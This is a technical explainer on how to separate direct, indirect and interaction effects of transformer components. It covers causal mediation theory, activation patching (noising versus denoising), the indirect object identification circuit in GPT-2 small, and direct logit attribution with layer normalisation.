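# Indirect causal paths and the limits of single-direction explanations of language models

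## Paths through a transformer, and direct, indirect and total effects

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behavior by its internal computations. Its explanations of language models often rely on a single vector that researchers treat as the measure of some concept, or a single unit near the output that copies the right word into place. Such an explanation can be right about the last step but wrong about the cause, because earlier parts of the model also affect the result through the layers in between. Most current language models are transformers, so tracing these effects requires some knowledge of the routes a signal can take from a transformer's input to its output.

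### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the sequence, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that all layers use but that does no processing of its own.

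Each layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Write $z^l$ for the residual stream at one position after layer $l$, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ for what the attention layer and the MLP add there. Then

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the logits.

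An attention layer is a set of heads that work in parallel. Heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of query and key, after a softmax, gives each position a weight, and the head "attends" to the positions where the weight is high. It then sums the values by weight, multiplies the sum by its output matrix and adds the result to the stream. So queries and keys determine where a head copies from, and values determine what it copies. An earlier component can therefore affect a later head through the query, the key or the value. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-, K- and V-composition when the earlier component is also a head.

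An MLP works on one position at a time. It projects the stream onto a layer of hidden neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their nonlinearity complicates analysis by making it harder to split the logits into a sum of separate contributions. In a model without MLPs, this split is possible once the attention weights are frozen, because the logits are then a linear function of the tokens (normalisation aside).

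### One output, many routes

Take any head, with output $a$. What it adds stays in the stream until the end, unless something later cancels it, and $W_U$ acts on it there. Every later layer also receives $a$ as part of its input. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts both facts in one line, leaving out the normalisation:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a),$$

where $R$ stands for the computation that follows: the MLP of the same layer and all subsequent layers. The term $W_U\,a$ is the head's direct part and $W_U\,R(a)$ its indirect part. The indirect term needs some care, since later layers would add something to the stream even if the head contributed nothing. Only the part of $R$ that changes when $a$ changes belongs to the head.

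How many routes are there? Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, write out the smallest interesting case, a network with two blocks $f_0$ and $f_1$ that each add their output to their input:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path: through both blocks, through $f_1$ only, through $f_0$ only, and through neither. Each additional block doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of two blocks each, or 24 blocks. After its first MLP, 22 blocks remain, so the MLP's output can reach the logits by $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, paths, counting whole blocks and ignoring token positions. Only the path that skips all 22 blocks is direct.

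Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that a small set of fairly short paths often contributes most of the effect in residual networks, so indirect routes are not important just because there are many of them. The effects of the routes also do not simply add up, because $f_1(f_0(x) + x)$ equals $f_1(f_0(x)) + f_1(x)$ only if $f_1$ is linear, and MLPs are nonlinear.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

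*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a causal graph and defines three quantities that measure the effect of changing a component's output. Let $z$ be the output's normal value, $z'$ its replacement, and $Y$ the measure of behaviour, for instance the logit of one token.

- The total effect is the whole change in $Y$ when the component takes the value $z'$ and everything downstream recomputes.
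- The direct effect is the change in $Y$ when the component takes the value $z'$ while all other components stay frozen at the values they had in the unedited run.
- The indirect effect is the change that reaches $Y$ by every route except the direct one. The output matrix still receives $z$ from the component itself, but the later components respond as if it had written $z'$.

"Removing" a component means replacing its value with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. The sizes of the direct, indirect and total effects all depend on the choice of replacement.

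The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, so only a component writing at that position has a direct path to the prediction. A change at an earlier position must pass through at least one attention head to affect the prediction.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, compute the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. For logits, this agrees with the definition above if the final rescaling is held fixed, because the last step then only adds up the components' outputs. For probabilities, or for a nonlinear receiver in the middle of the network, the two results can differ, and the difference is an interaction effect.

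"Indirect effect" has a second meaning in causal mediation analysis, where the input is what changes and the component is the mediator. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, defines the natural direct effect of changing an input $x$ to $x'$ as the effect through pathways other than the mediator, and the natural indirect effect as the part that goes through it. If a researcher replaces a head's output with its value on another prompt, the resulting change in the model's output is therefore both the total effect of that replacement and an estimate of the prompt's indirect effect through the head. The two meanings differ in whose effect they describe. An MLP's indirect effect travels through later components, while a prompt's indirect effect through an MLP is the share of the prompt's influence that the MLP transmits.

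### A worked example

In a hypothetical model, two components affect a logit. An early MLP writes $m = 2$, or 0 if removed. A late head reads $m$ and writes $h = 1.5m = 3$. The logit is $0.5m + h = 1 + 3 = 4$.

| Component | Writes | Direct contribution to the logit | Logit after removal | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early MLP | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Late head | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | | 4 | | 7 |

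Direct logit attribution measures the direct contributions by looking only at the output, and it attributes three quarters of the logit to the head. But removing the head leaves a logit of 1, while removing the MLP leaves 0, because the head's output then also falls to 0. To separate the MLP's direct and indirect effects, we can remove the MLP while freezing the head's output at 3. The logit then falls only to 3, so the MLP's direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect is 3. No component comes after the head, so its total effect equals its direct effect.

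The drops in the logit from the two removals sum to 7, more than the logit itself, because the sum counts one route twice. The route from the MLP through the head to the logit carries 3, and either removal cuts it. Counting each route once gives 4 again, with 1 directly from the MLP and 3 through the head. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a general formula for the gap between the summed effects of single replacements and the effect of making them all together. In this example, the correction is −3.

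Real models show the same split between early and late components. McGrath and colleagues measured the effects of removing each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. Removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while removing the very last layers had almost no effect beyond the direct one.

Poonia and Jain found a result even closer to the toy model. They gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, multiple-choice questions under system prompts that differed only in the token naming a persona, such as "good student" or "Asian student". They picked questions that the model answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under another, and copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. Across all ten pairs of personas, the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the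 attention layers 9 to 11 had a high total effect. When they instead swapped an MLP's output just before the final normalisation, too late for any other component to respond, only MLPs near the end of the network had any effect.

Patching the first MLP at the persona token alone did nearly as much as patching it at every position. No direct path runs from that token to the answer, so the architecture rules out a direct effect there, and the informative result is the size of the total effect. When the researchers swapped in MLP activations from a different kind of persona, several heads that had attended strongly to the persona token attended to it much less, which is consistent with those heads using the early MLPs' output. However, the behaviour itself is weak, with negative personas lowering the probability of the correct answer by 0.0027 on average.

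### What a single direction or a single head is supposed to explain

A direction is a fixed vector $v$ in the residual stream. The projection of the stream onto $v$ is used to measure some concept or disposition, and in a single-direction explanation, a behaviour comes from $v$ or passes through it. A single-late-head explanation attributes the behaviour to one attention head close to the output, usually because that head writes strongly towards the right token. Either explanation can answer one of four distinct questions well while people take it as the answer to another.

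In the worked example, the MLP writes the signal. The head has the largest direct contribution, but its 3 is a scaled copy of what the MLP supplied, so it is a mistake to name the head as the source.

A single direction can in principle carry a signal across many layers, because layers read from the residual stream and write to it by linear projection, and what a layer adds persists until something deletes it. But the effect of deleting a direction depends on where it is deleted. Suppose the MLP writes along $v$ and the head writes its copy along some other direction. Deleting $v$ before the head reads it removes the full effect of 4, while deleting it afterward removes only 1.

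*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that look identical when researchers patch one component at a time. In one, component A affects the output C through component B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B reads from A and boosts or cancels the signal. To tell them apart, researchers have to test the individual connections, which is the purpose of path patching.

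Knowing where in a network a behaviour arises does not establish what would change it. Localisation, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the word, identifies which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what they compute. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) makes a similar distinction for practical work on bias: ablation helps to find the layer where the bias sits, but it does not precisely measure the direction in which to push that layer's activations to reduce it.

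A compact explanation can be enough to control a behaviour. A later layer can access an earlier one only through the residual stream, so if everything relevant passes through one direction at some depth, controlling that direction controls the behaviour, however many components wrote to it. Someone who wants only to switch the behaviour off may not need to know which components those were. But whether anything relevant takes another route has to be tested, because a high reading along $v$ does not rule it out.

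### The indirect object task

Many experiments on these questions use the same small test case, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this task. Suppose the text so far is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

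The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues took replacement values from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Below, head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

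| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the last position and steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
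| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if someone removes the name movers |

The name movers carry out the last step, outputting "Mary". They attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and in a general test of copying, the name they attended to was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time. Looking only at the output would identify the name movers but would not explain why they attend to "Mary".

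That information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads, which write the position of the first "John" into the stream at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads then copy it to the last position, where the name movers' queries read it. Wang and colleagues tested this account by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Inverting the information about position brought the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Inverting the information about the subject's identity as well brought it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The name movers were still copying a name, but it was the wrong one. Exactly how the stream encodes the position remained unclear, so the account is less certain on this point than on which heads write and read the information.

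Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside the 26-head circuit except the MLPs, embeddings and normalisation, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues still call the circuit the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour, though the task is small. But the MLPs left intact matter a lot. Knocking out the first MLP alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the later MLPs made little difference, but knocking them all out together brought the logit difference to −1.1. The task therefore needs the MLPs, but these results don't show what they contribute, which Wang and colleagues left to future work.

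The meaning of "direct effect" also depends on which components are frozen. When Wang and colleagues measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they freeze the other heads but let the MLPs recompute. Their direct effect can therefore include the response of later MLPs, which McGrath and colleagues count as indirect.

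## What causal theory says about splitting an effect among paths

Epidemiologists and computer scientists developed the definitions that interpretability researchers now use to split an effect into direct and indirect parts, mostly to study drugs and hiring disputes. The theory specifies what each patching experiment measures. It also shows that in a nonlinear system, part of an effect may not belong to any single path.

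### Natural direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug causes headaches, so patients who take it also take aspirin, and the aspirin changes how well they recover. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses this example to separate two meanings of "the direct effect of the drug". The controlled direct effect is the change in recovery when every patient takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is the change when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Write $x$ for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Z$ for the aspirin and $Y$ for recovery, with subscripts for what the researcher sets:

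$$\text{CDE}_z = E[Y_{x,z} - Y_{x^*,z}], \qquad \text{NDE} = E[Y_{x,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}].$$

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for one person. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug doesn't work without it. The controlled direct effect is not zero if aspirin is held at any dose that lets the drug work.

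The indirect effect has no controlled version. Holding the aspirin fixed blocks the route through aspirin, but no variable sits on the direct route from drug to recovery, so there is nothing to hold fixed there. A year earlier, Pearl had described the whole concept as having no operational meaning for this reason. The 2001 paper gets around the problem by withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken under treatment:

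$$\text{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}].$$

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In general they don't, and Pearl proves a different relation:

$$\text{TE}(x,x^*) = \text{NDE}(x,x^*) - \text{NIE}(x^*,x).$$

The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. If everything is linear, reversing the change only flips the sign, so the total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect. Otherwise, the indirect effect of switching the treatment on can differ in size from that of switching it off. The two main kinds of activation patching differ in the same way.

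### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Pearl also wanted to measure the effect along any chosen set of paths. Fixing variables cannot isolate a path such as $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, because $Z$ and $W$ both have to change for the signal to get through. Pearl switches off arrows instead. Each variable is a function of its parents in the causal graph. The function receives a parent's new value if the arrow between them lies on a chosen path, and the parent's old value if it does not. If the graph also has the arrows $X \to W$ and $Z \to Y$, the outcome with only the long path switched on is

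$$Y = f_Y\big(z^*,\; f_W(f_Z(x),\, x^*)\big).$$

Subtracting the untreated outcome gives the effect along that path. Path patching applies the same construction to the components of a transformer.

This formula uses two values of $Z$ at once, the new one for $W$ and the old one for $Y$. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, showed that whether experiments can reveal the effect depends on this double use. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have needed without it. Pneumonia must then have its value under AZT where it acts on survival, and its value without AZT where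 it determines the antibiotics.

Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because it has to take different values along different paths. A variable $R$ (other than the cause itself) is a recanting witness if a chosen path runs from the cause through $R$ to the outcome, while some other route from $R$ to the outcome is switched off. No collection of experiments can then determine the effect without further assumptions. Experiments can determine it if there is no recanting witness and the variables have no hidden common causes. The same question about painkillers therefore has an answer, since headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

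The proof rests on a small counterexample. Imagine three equally common types of patient, and a variable $R$ that is 0 or 1. Two models of the world differ in how treatment changes $R$:

| Type of patient | Model 1: $R$ untreated → treated | Model 2: $R$ untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both models, $R$ is 1 for two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated ones, so every trial gives the same results in both. But treatment changes $R$ for every patient in Model 1 and only a third in Model 2. An effect that depends on a patient's values of $R$ both with and without treatment can therefore differ between the models, and no trial can both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated.

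This is still an obstacle in medical statistics. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a treatment with four paths to the outcome, two of which first pass through the same witness. Under standard assumptions, the data determine the combined effect of those two paths but not how to divide it between them. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) explain in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that dividing it would require the joint distribution of the witness under both treatments, which only strong, untestable restrictions could provide. Avin and colleagues note in their conclusions that linear models are an exception.

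### Why every component has a bypass

Transformers contain many recanting witnesses. When an attention head adds its output $h$ to the residual stream, the stream becomes $r + h$, where $r$ is everything else in the stream: its contents from before the layer, plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the routes that carry $r$ the head's bypass. An MLP's bypass is the stream that enters it, and the skip connection carries that stream past the MLP unchanged. In models such as the Pythia family, where a layer's attention and MLP work in parallel on the same input, a head's bypass also includes the MLP of its layer. Every component has a bypass because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it.

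Anything upstream of the head affects the output through both $h$ and the bypass $r$. The upstream stream is therefore a recanting witness, because isolating the effect through $h$ requires it to have its clean value where the head reads it and its corrupted value in the bypass.

In a clinical trial, this would rule out an answer, because Avin and colleagues' theorem is about units that nobody can observe under two treatments. Pearl remarks that estimating natural effects would mean testing the same patients twice, and for a language model the second test is another forward pass. A researcher can run the model on both prompts, save all the activations and combine them in a third run. Path-specific effects in a transformer are therefore computable for any pair of prompts, however many witnesses there are, but the effects of the separate paths may not add up to the total effect.

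### What noising and denoising measure

Four runs are enough to describe patching one component. Let a prime mark values from the corrupted prompt, and let $Y(r,h)$ be the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, when the bypass carries $r$ and the component writes $h$.

| Run | Bypass | Component | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | $Y(r,h)$ |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | $Y(r,h')$ |
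| Denoising | corrupted | clean | $Y(r',h)$ |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | $Y(r',h')$ |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define four quantities from these results:

- The pure indirect effect, $\text{PIE} = Y(r',h) - Y(r',h')$, is the gain from restoring the component while its bypass stays corrupted.
- The natural indirect effect, $\text{NIE} = Y(r,h) - Y(r,h')$, is the loss from corrupting the component while its bypass stays clean.
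- The pure direct effect, $\text{PDE} = Y(r,h') - Y(r',h')$, is the gain from restoring the bypass while the component stays corrupted.
- The mediated interaction, $\text{INT} = Y(r,h) - Y(r',h) - Y(r,h') + Y(r',h')$, is the difference that the state of the bypass makes to the component's effect.

Denoising measures the PIE and noising measures the NIE. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT},$$

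and since the total effect is $Y(r,h) - Y(r',h')$, the same cancellation gives

$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}.$$

The pure indirect effect (PIE) and the pure direct effect (PDE) are both path-specific effects in Pearl's sense. Switching off the bypass arrows leaves the PIE, and switching off the arrow from the component to the stream leaves the PDE. The interaction is the part of the total effect that neither set of paths produces alone.

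"Direct" here means "around this component", so the PDE covers every route past it, including routes through later heads and MLPs, and differs from the component's own direct effect on the logits. The PIE likewise includes whatever later components do with $h$. Pearl's indirect effect, with the corrupted prompt as the reference, is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. They follow a later convention from epidemiology and use NIE for what noising measures, since noising is the more common experiment.

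When variables interact, researchers dividing a total effect among paths have to choose which path's share includes the interaction. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. With one mediator, there are two ways to write the total effect as a direct plus an indirect effect, and they differ only in which part includes the interaction. With two mediators, where the first can affect the second, there are four paths and 24 valid ways to divide the total among them. With $n$ mediators there are $(2^n)!$ ways, which is 40,320 for three mediators. If interactions are present, a statement like "this path carries 60% of the effect" is incomplete unless the researcher says which division it uses.

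In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argued that the interaction, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can carry clinical information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of transformers. A positive INT means the component contributes more when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a negative INT means it contributes less, but the sign alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

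### An AND and an OR

Let a component $M$ and its bypass $B$ both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table compares three rules for computing the output from $M$ and $B$. The first adds them, the second requires both to be 1, and the third requires at least one to be 1.

| Rule | Clean | Noising | Denoising | Corrupted | PIE | NIE | PDE | INT | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
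| $Y = M + B$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $Y = MB$ (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y = M + B - MB$ (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Under AND, the whole effect is interaction. Restoring $M$ or $B$ alone leaves the output at 0, but restoring both raises it to 1. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two must act on the disease together. The pure direct and indirect effects are both zero, but the drug works. Under OR, restoring $M$ or $B$ alone has an effect of 1, and restoring both also has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1 to correct for double counting.

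Running only one of the two experiments can be badly misleading, because the result of one doesn't imply the result of the other. Noising makes $M$ look essential under AND and irrelevant under OR, and denoising does the reverse. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

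The same arithmetic applies to a direction. Let $M$ be the projection of the stream onto a vector $v$, and $B$ the rest of the stream. If the behaviour passes through $v$ alone, the rest of the stream makes no difference, so PIE, NIE and total effect must all be equal, with PDE and INT both zero. Under AND, noising the direction removes the entire behaviour even though the PIE is zero. Under OR, denoising the direction restores the entire behaviour even though the behaviour would occur without it. A single-direction explanation therefore has to pass both tests, with noising removing the entire behaviour and denoising restoring it.

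A direction can pass both tests and still not be the origin of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. If the corrupted prompt is random words, denoising the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. The neuron's clean value already reflects the clean head and embeddings, so copying that value into the corrupted run also copies their contributions. A high PIE for a late component therefore includes the contributions of everything that feeds into it.

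### How large the interaction can be

Let $\delta_M = h - h'$ and $\delta_B = r - r'$ be the distances, as vectors, that the change of prompt moves the component's output and its bypass. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the stream at that point into the final measure of behaviour. It comprises all the computation downstream. Now imagine two dials, $s$ for the component and $t$ for the bypass, each running from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean):

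$$g(s,t) = \Psi(r' + h' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B).$$

The four runs are the four corners of this square. The NIE is the change in $g$ when $s$ goes from 0 to 1 with $t$ at 1, and the PIE is the same change with $t$ at 0. Their difference depends on how the slope in $s$ varies with $t$, which is a mixed second derivative. Integrating it over the square gives

$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt = \delta_M^\top \bar H\,\delta_B,$$

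where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ (the Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram $P$ that the four runs span in the residual stream. The bound follows directly:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\;\|\delta_B\|\;\max_{z\in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

The last factor is the largest curvature of the downstream map anywhere between the four runs. If both displacements halve and the curvature stays about the same, the bound falls to about a quarter. In the AND and OR examples, both displacements are 1, and the mixed derivative is 1 for AND and −1 for OR, so the formula gives exactly the values in the table.

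The formula requires $\Psi$ to be twice differentiable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this holds for the usual smooth components of transformers, including softmax, layer normalisation and the GeLU and SwiGLU activation functions. The definition of INT from four runs does not require it.

INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of changing the two are additive across the four runs. An affine downstream map (a linear map plus a constant) meets this second condition however far apart the prompts are. This is the best theoretical argument for scoring components one at a time. Where the later layers act almost linearly on the difference between two prompts, noising and denoising agree, and a component's score hardly depends on the state of its bypass. Real models need not behave this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues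 found that interactions in GPT-2 and other models range from negligible to large enough to change the ranking of the heads.

The bound also means that INT must be small, whatever the circuit, when switching between two prompts barely changes the component or its bypass. This can happen when the prompts differ in a single word. Agreement between noising and denoising on such a pair is therefore weak evidence that the component works independently on other prompts. Four forward passes give the exact INT for any pair, so there is little reason to guess it.

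### Effects of sets of components

Researchers rarely stop at one component. They score components singly, collect the high scorers into a circuit, and then patch many at once. Let $Y(S)$ be the result of a clean run in which every component in the set $S$ has its corrupted value, so that $Y(\emptyset)$ is the clean result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(S) = \sum_{i\in S} \text{NIE}(i) + \sum_{K\subseteq S,\; |K|\ge 2} \text{xINT}(K).$$

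Each xINT is a cross-interaction, one for every subset of two or more components. For a pair it is

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A,B) - Y(\emptyset).$$

Larger subsets follow the same pattern of alternating signs,

$$\text{xINT}(K) = \sum_{J\subseteq K} (-1)^{|K|-|J|+1}\,Y(J).$$

The proof sums these terms over all subsets, which cancels every intermediate result and leaves only $Y(\emptyset)$ and $Y(S)$. Splitting each NIE into PIE plus INT then gives a sum with three parts: what each component does alone, how each interacts with its bypass, and how the patched components interact with one another.

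The earlier example of an MLP that feeds a late head shows that these interactions differ. The correction of −3 is the pair's cross-interaction, and it arises only because the head depends on the MLP. The model is linear and the head's INT is zero, so single scores can fail to add up even without curvature. Redundancy produces a cross-interaction of the opposite sign. If either of two components can produce an output of 1 on its own, removing one changes nothing but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. A one-at-a-time noising sweep would give both components a score of zero.

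Measuring the joint effect of a set of components takes one patched run per prompt. Explaining that effect takes far more computation, because a set of $n$ components has $2^n - n - 1$ cross-interactions, or about 67 million for a circuit of 26 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the only methods guaranteed to control for interactions require a full combinatorial or recursive search, which is intractable for the models people now want to understand.

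### Counting the paths

Paths multiply just as quickly. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path goes through one of the 12 heads or skips them all, which makes 13 options, and then goes through the MLP or skips it, which makes 2. Ignoring token positions and the difference between a head's query, key and value inputs, the number of paths from the embedding to the logits is

$$(13 \times 2)^{12} = 26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16},$$

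or about $10^{17}$. (The 4.2 million paths counted earlier were for whole attention layers and MLPs, starting from the first MLP's output.) At a thousand paths per second, testing each one on a single pair of prompts would take about three million years. Counting query, key and value inputs separately raises the number to about $3 \times 10^{22}$, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

A model has far fewer single connections than paths. GPT-2 small has 11,611 connections, counting one from each component or embedding to each later component it can write to and one to the output, so a researcher can test them all individually. But these tests don't determine the effects of the paths, because a path is a chain of connections with nonlinear functions between them, and a connection may matter only when another one is active.

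Automated searches save work by pruning. The method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the output, keeps the incoming connections that matter when patched, and repeats this for the components they come from. It never examines paths that run through a connection it has dropped. This is sensible if important paths consist of connections that look important when patched, but when two connections act as an OR, the search can drop one that would have mattered without the other. Gradient-based methods avoid testing paths one by one, but they approximate the nonlinear parts.

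A researcher can also test all the remaining paths together by keeping the proposed paths clean, giving everything else its corrupted value, and checking whether the behaviour survives. This takes one run per prompt and gives much stronger evidence than a list of high scores, but it shows only the combined effect of the excluded paths. If one excluded path raises the logit difference by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the result is the same as if neither had any effect, and the proposed explanation will fail on prompts where only one of them is active. A claim to have checked all the paths can therefore be true only of the excluded paths as a group, on the prompts tested, because $10^{17}$ paths cannot be checked one by one, let alone in combination.

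## Reading each component's contribution off the output

The direct paths from components at the last position to the logits are a small group that can be measured without intervention. Direct logit attribution uses an ordinary run to measure what each component contributes along its direct path.

### Splitting a logit into terms

Leave normalisation aside for now. After the last layer $L$, the stream at the last position is the embedding plus everything the layers have added there. The logit of a token $y$ is the dot product of that stream with $w_y$, the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so

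$$\text{logit}_y = w_y\cdot z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_y\cdot a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_y\cdot m^l.$$

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each attention layer's term further, first by head and then by source position. The first split works because the layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the second because each head's output is a weighted sum of values from the positions it attends to. Each resulting term is the direct contribution of one source token, through one head, to one logit. An MLP's term can be split by neuron in the same way.

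To explain a choice between two answers, researchers replace $w_y$ with the difference between the two tokens' vectors, and the terms then add up to the logit difference. In the indirect object task, they project each head's output onto the "Mary" vector minus the "John" vector, which identifies the name mover heads.

The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. Ignoring normalisation, this gives a running total of the components' contributions to the logits. For example, the result after layer 6 is what the logits would be if every later layer added nothing.

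The terms can be positive or negative, so a component's share depends on which total it is measured against. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and split its predictions among 46,080 components, counting each MLP neuron and each dimension of a head's output separately. For the median prediction, it took 53 components to reach 90% of the net total, 11,974 to reach 90% of the positive terms alone, and 23,971 to reach 90% of the absolute values. The results also depend on the unit, since attention's share of the components needed rose from 27% to 45% when Oskin counted whole heads instead of single dimensions.

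### The treatment of layer normalisation

The final normalisation sits between the stream and the unembedding matrix. For a vector $x$, layer normalisation computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. (RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the mean.) Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear steps, so a researcher can apply them to each component separately. Dividing by $\sigma$ is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream. The usual solution is to record $\sigma$ during the run and use that value for every component $c$:

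$$A_y(c) = w_y\cdot\left[\gamma\odot\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(z^L)}\right].$$

These terms and the constant $w_y\cdot\beta$ add up exactly to the logit. Normalising each component by its own standard deviation would inflate the small components, and the terms would no longer add up to the logit.

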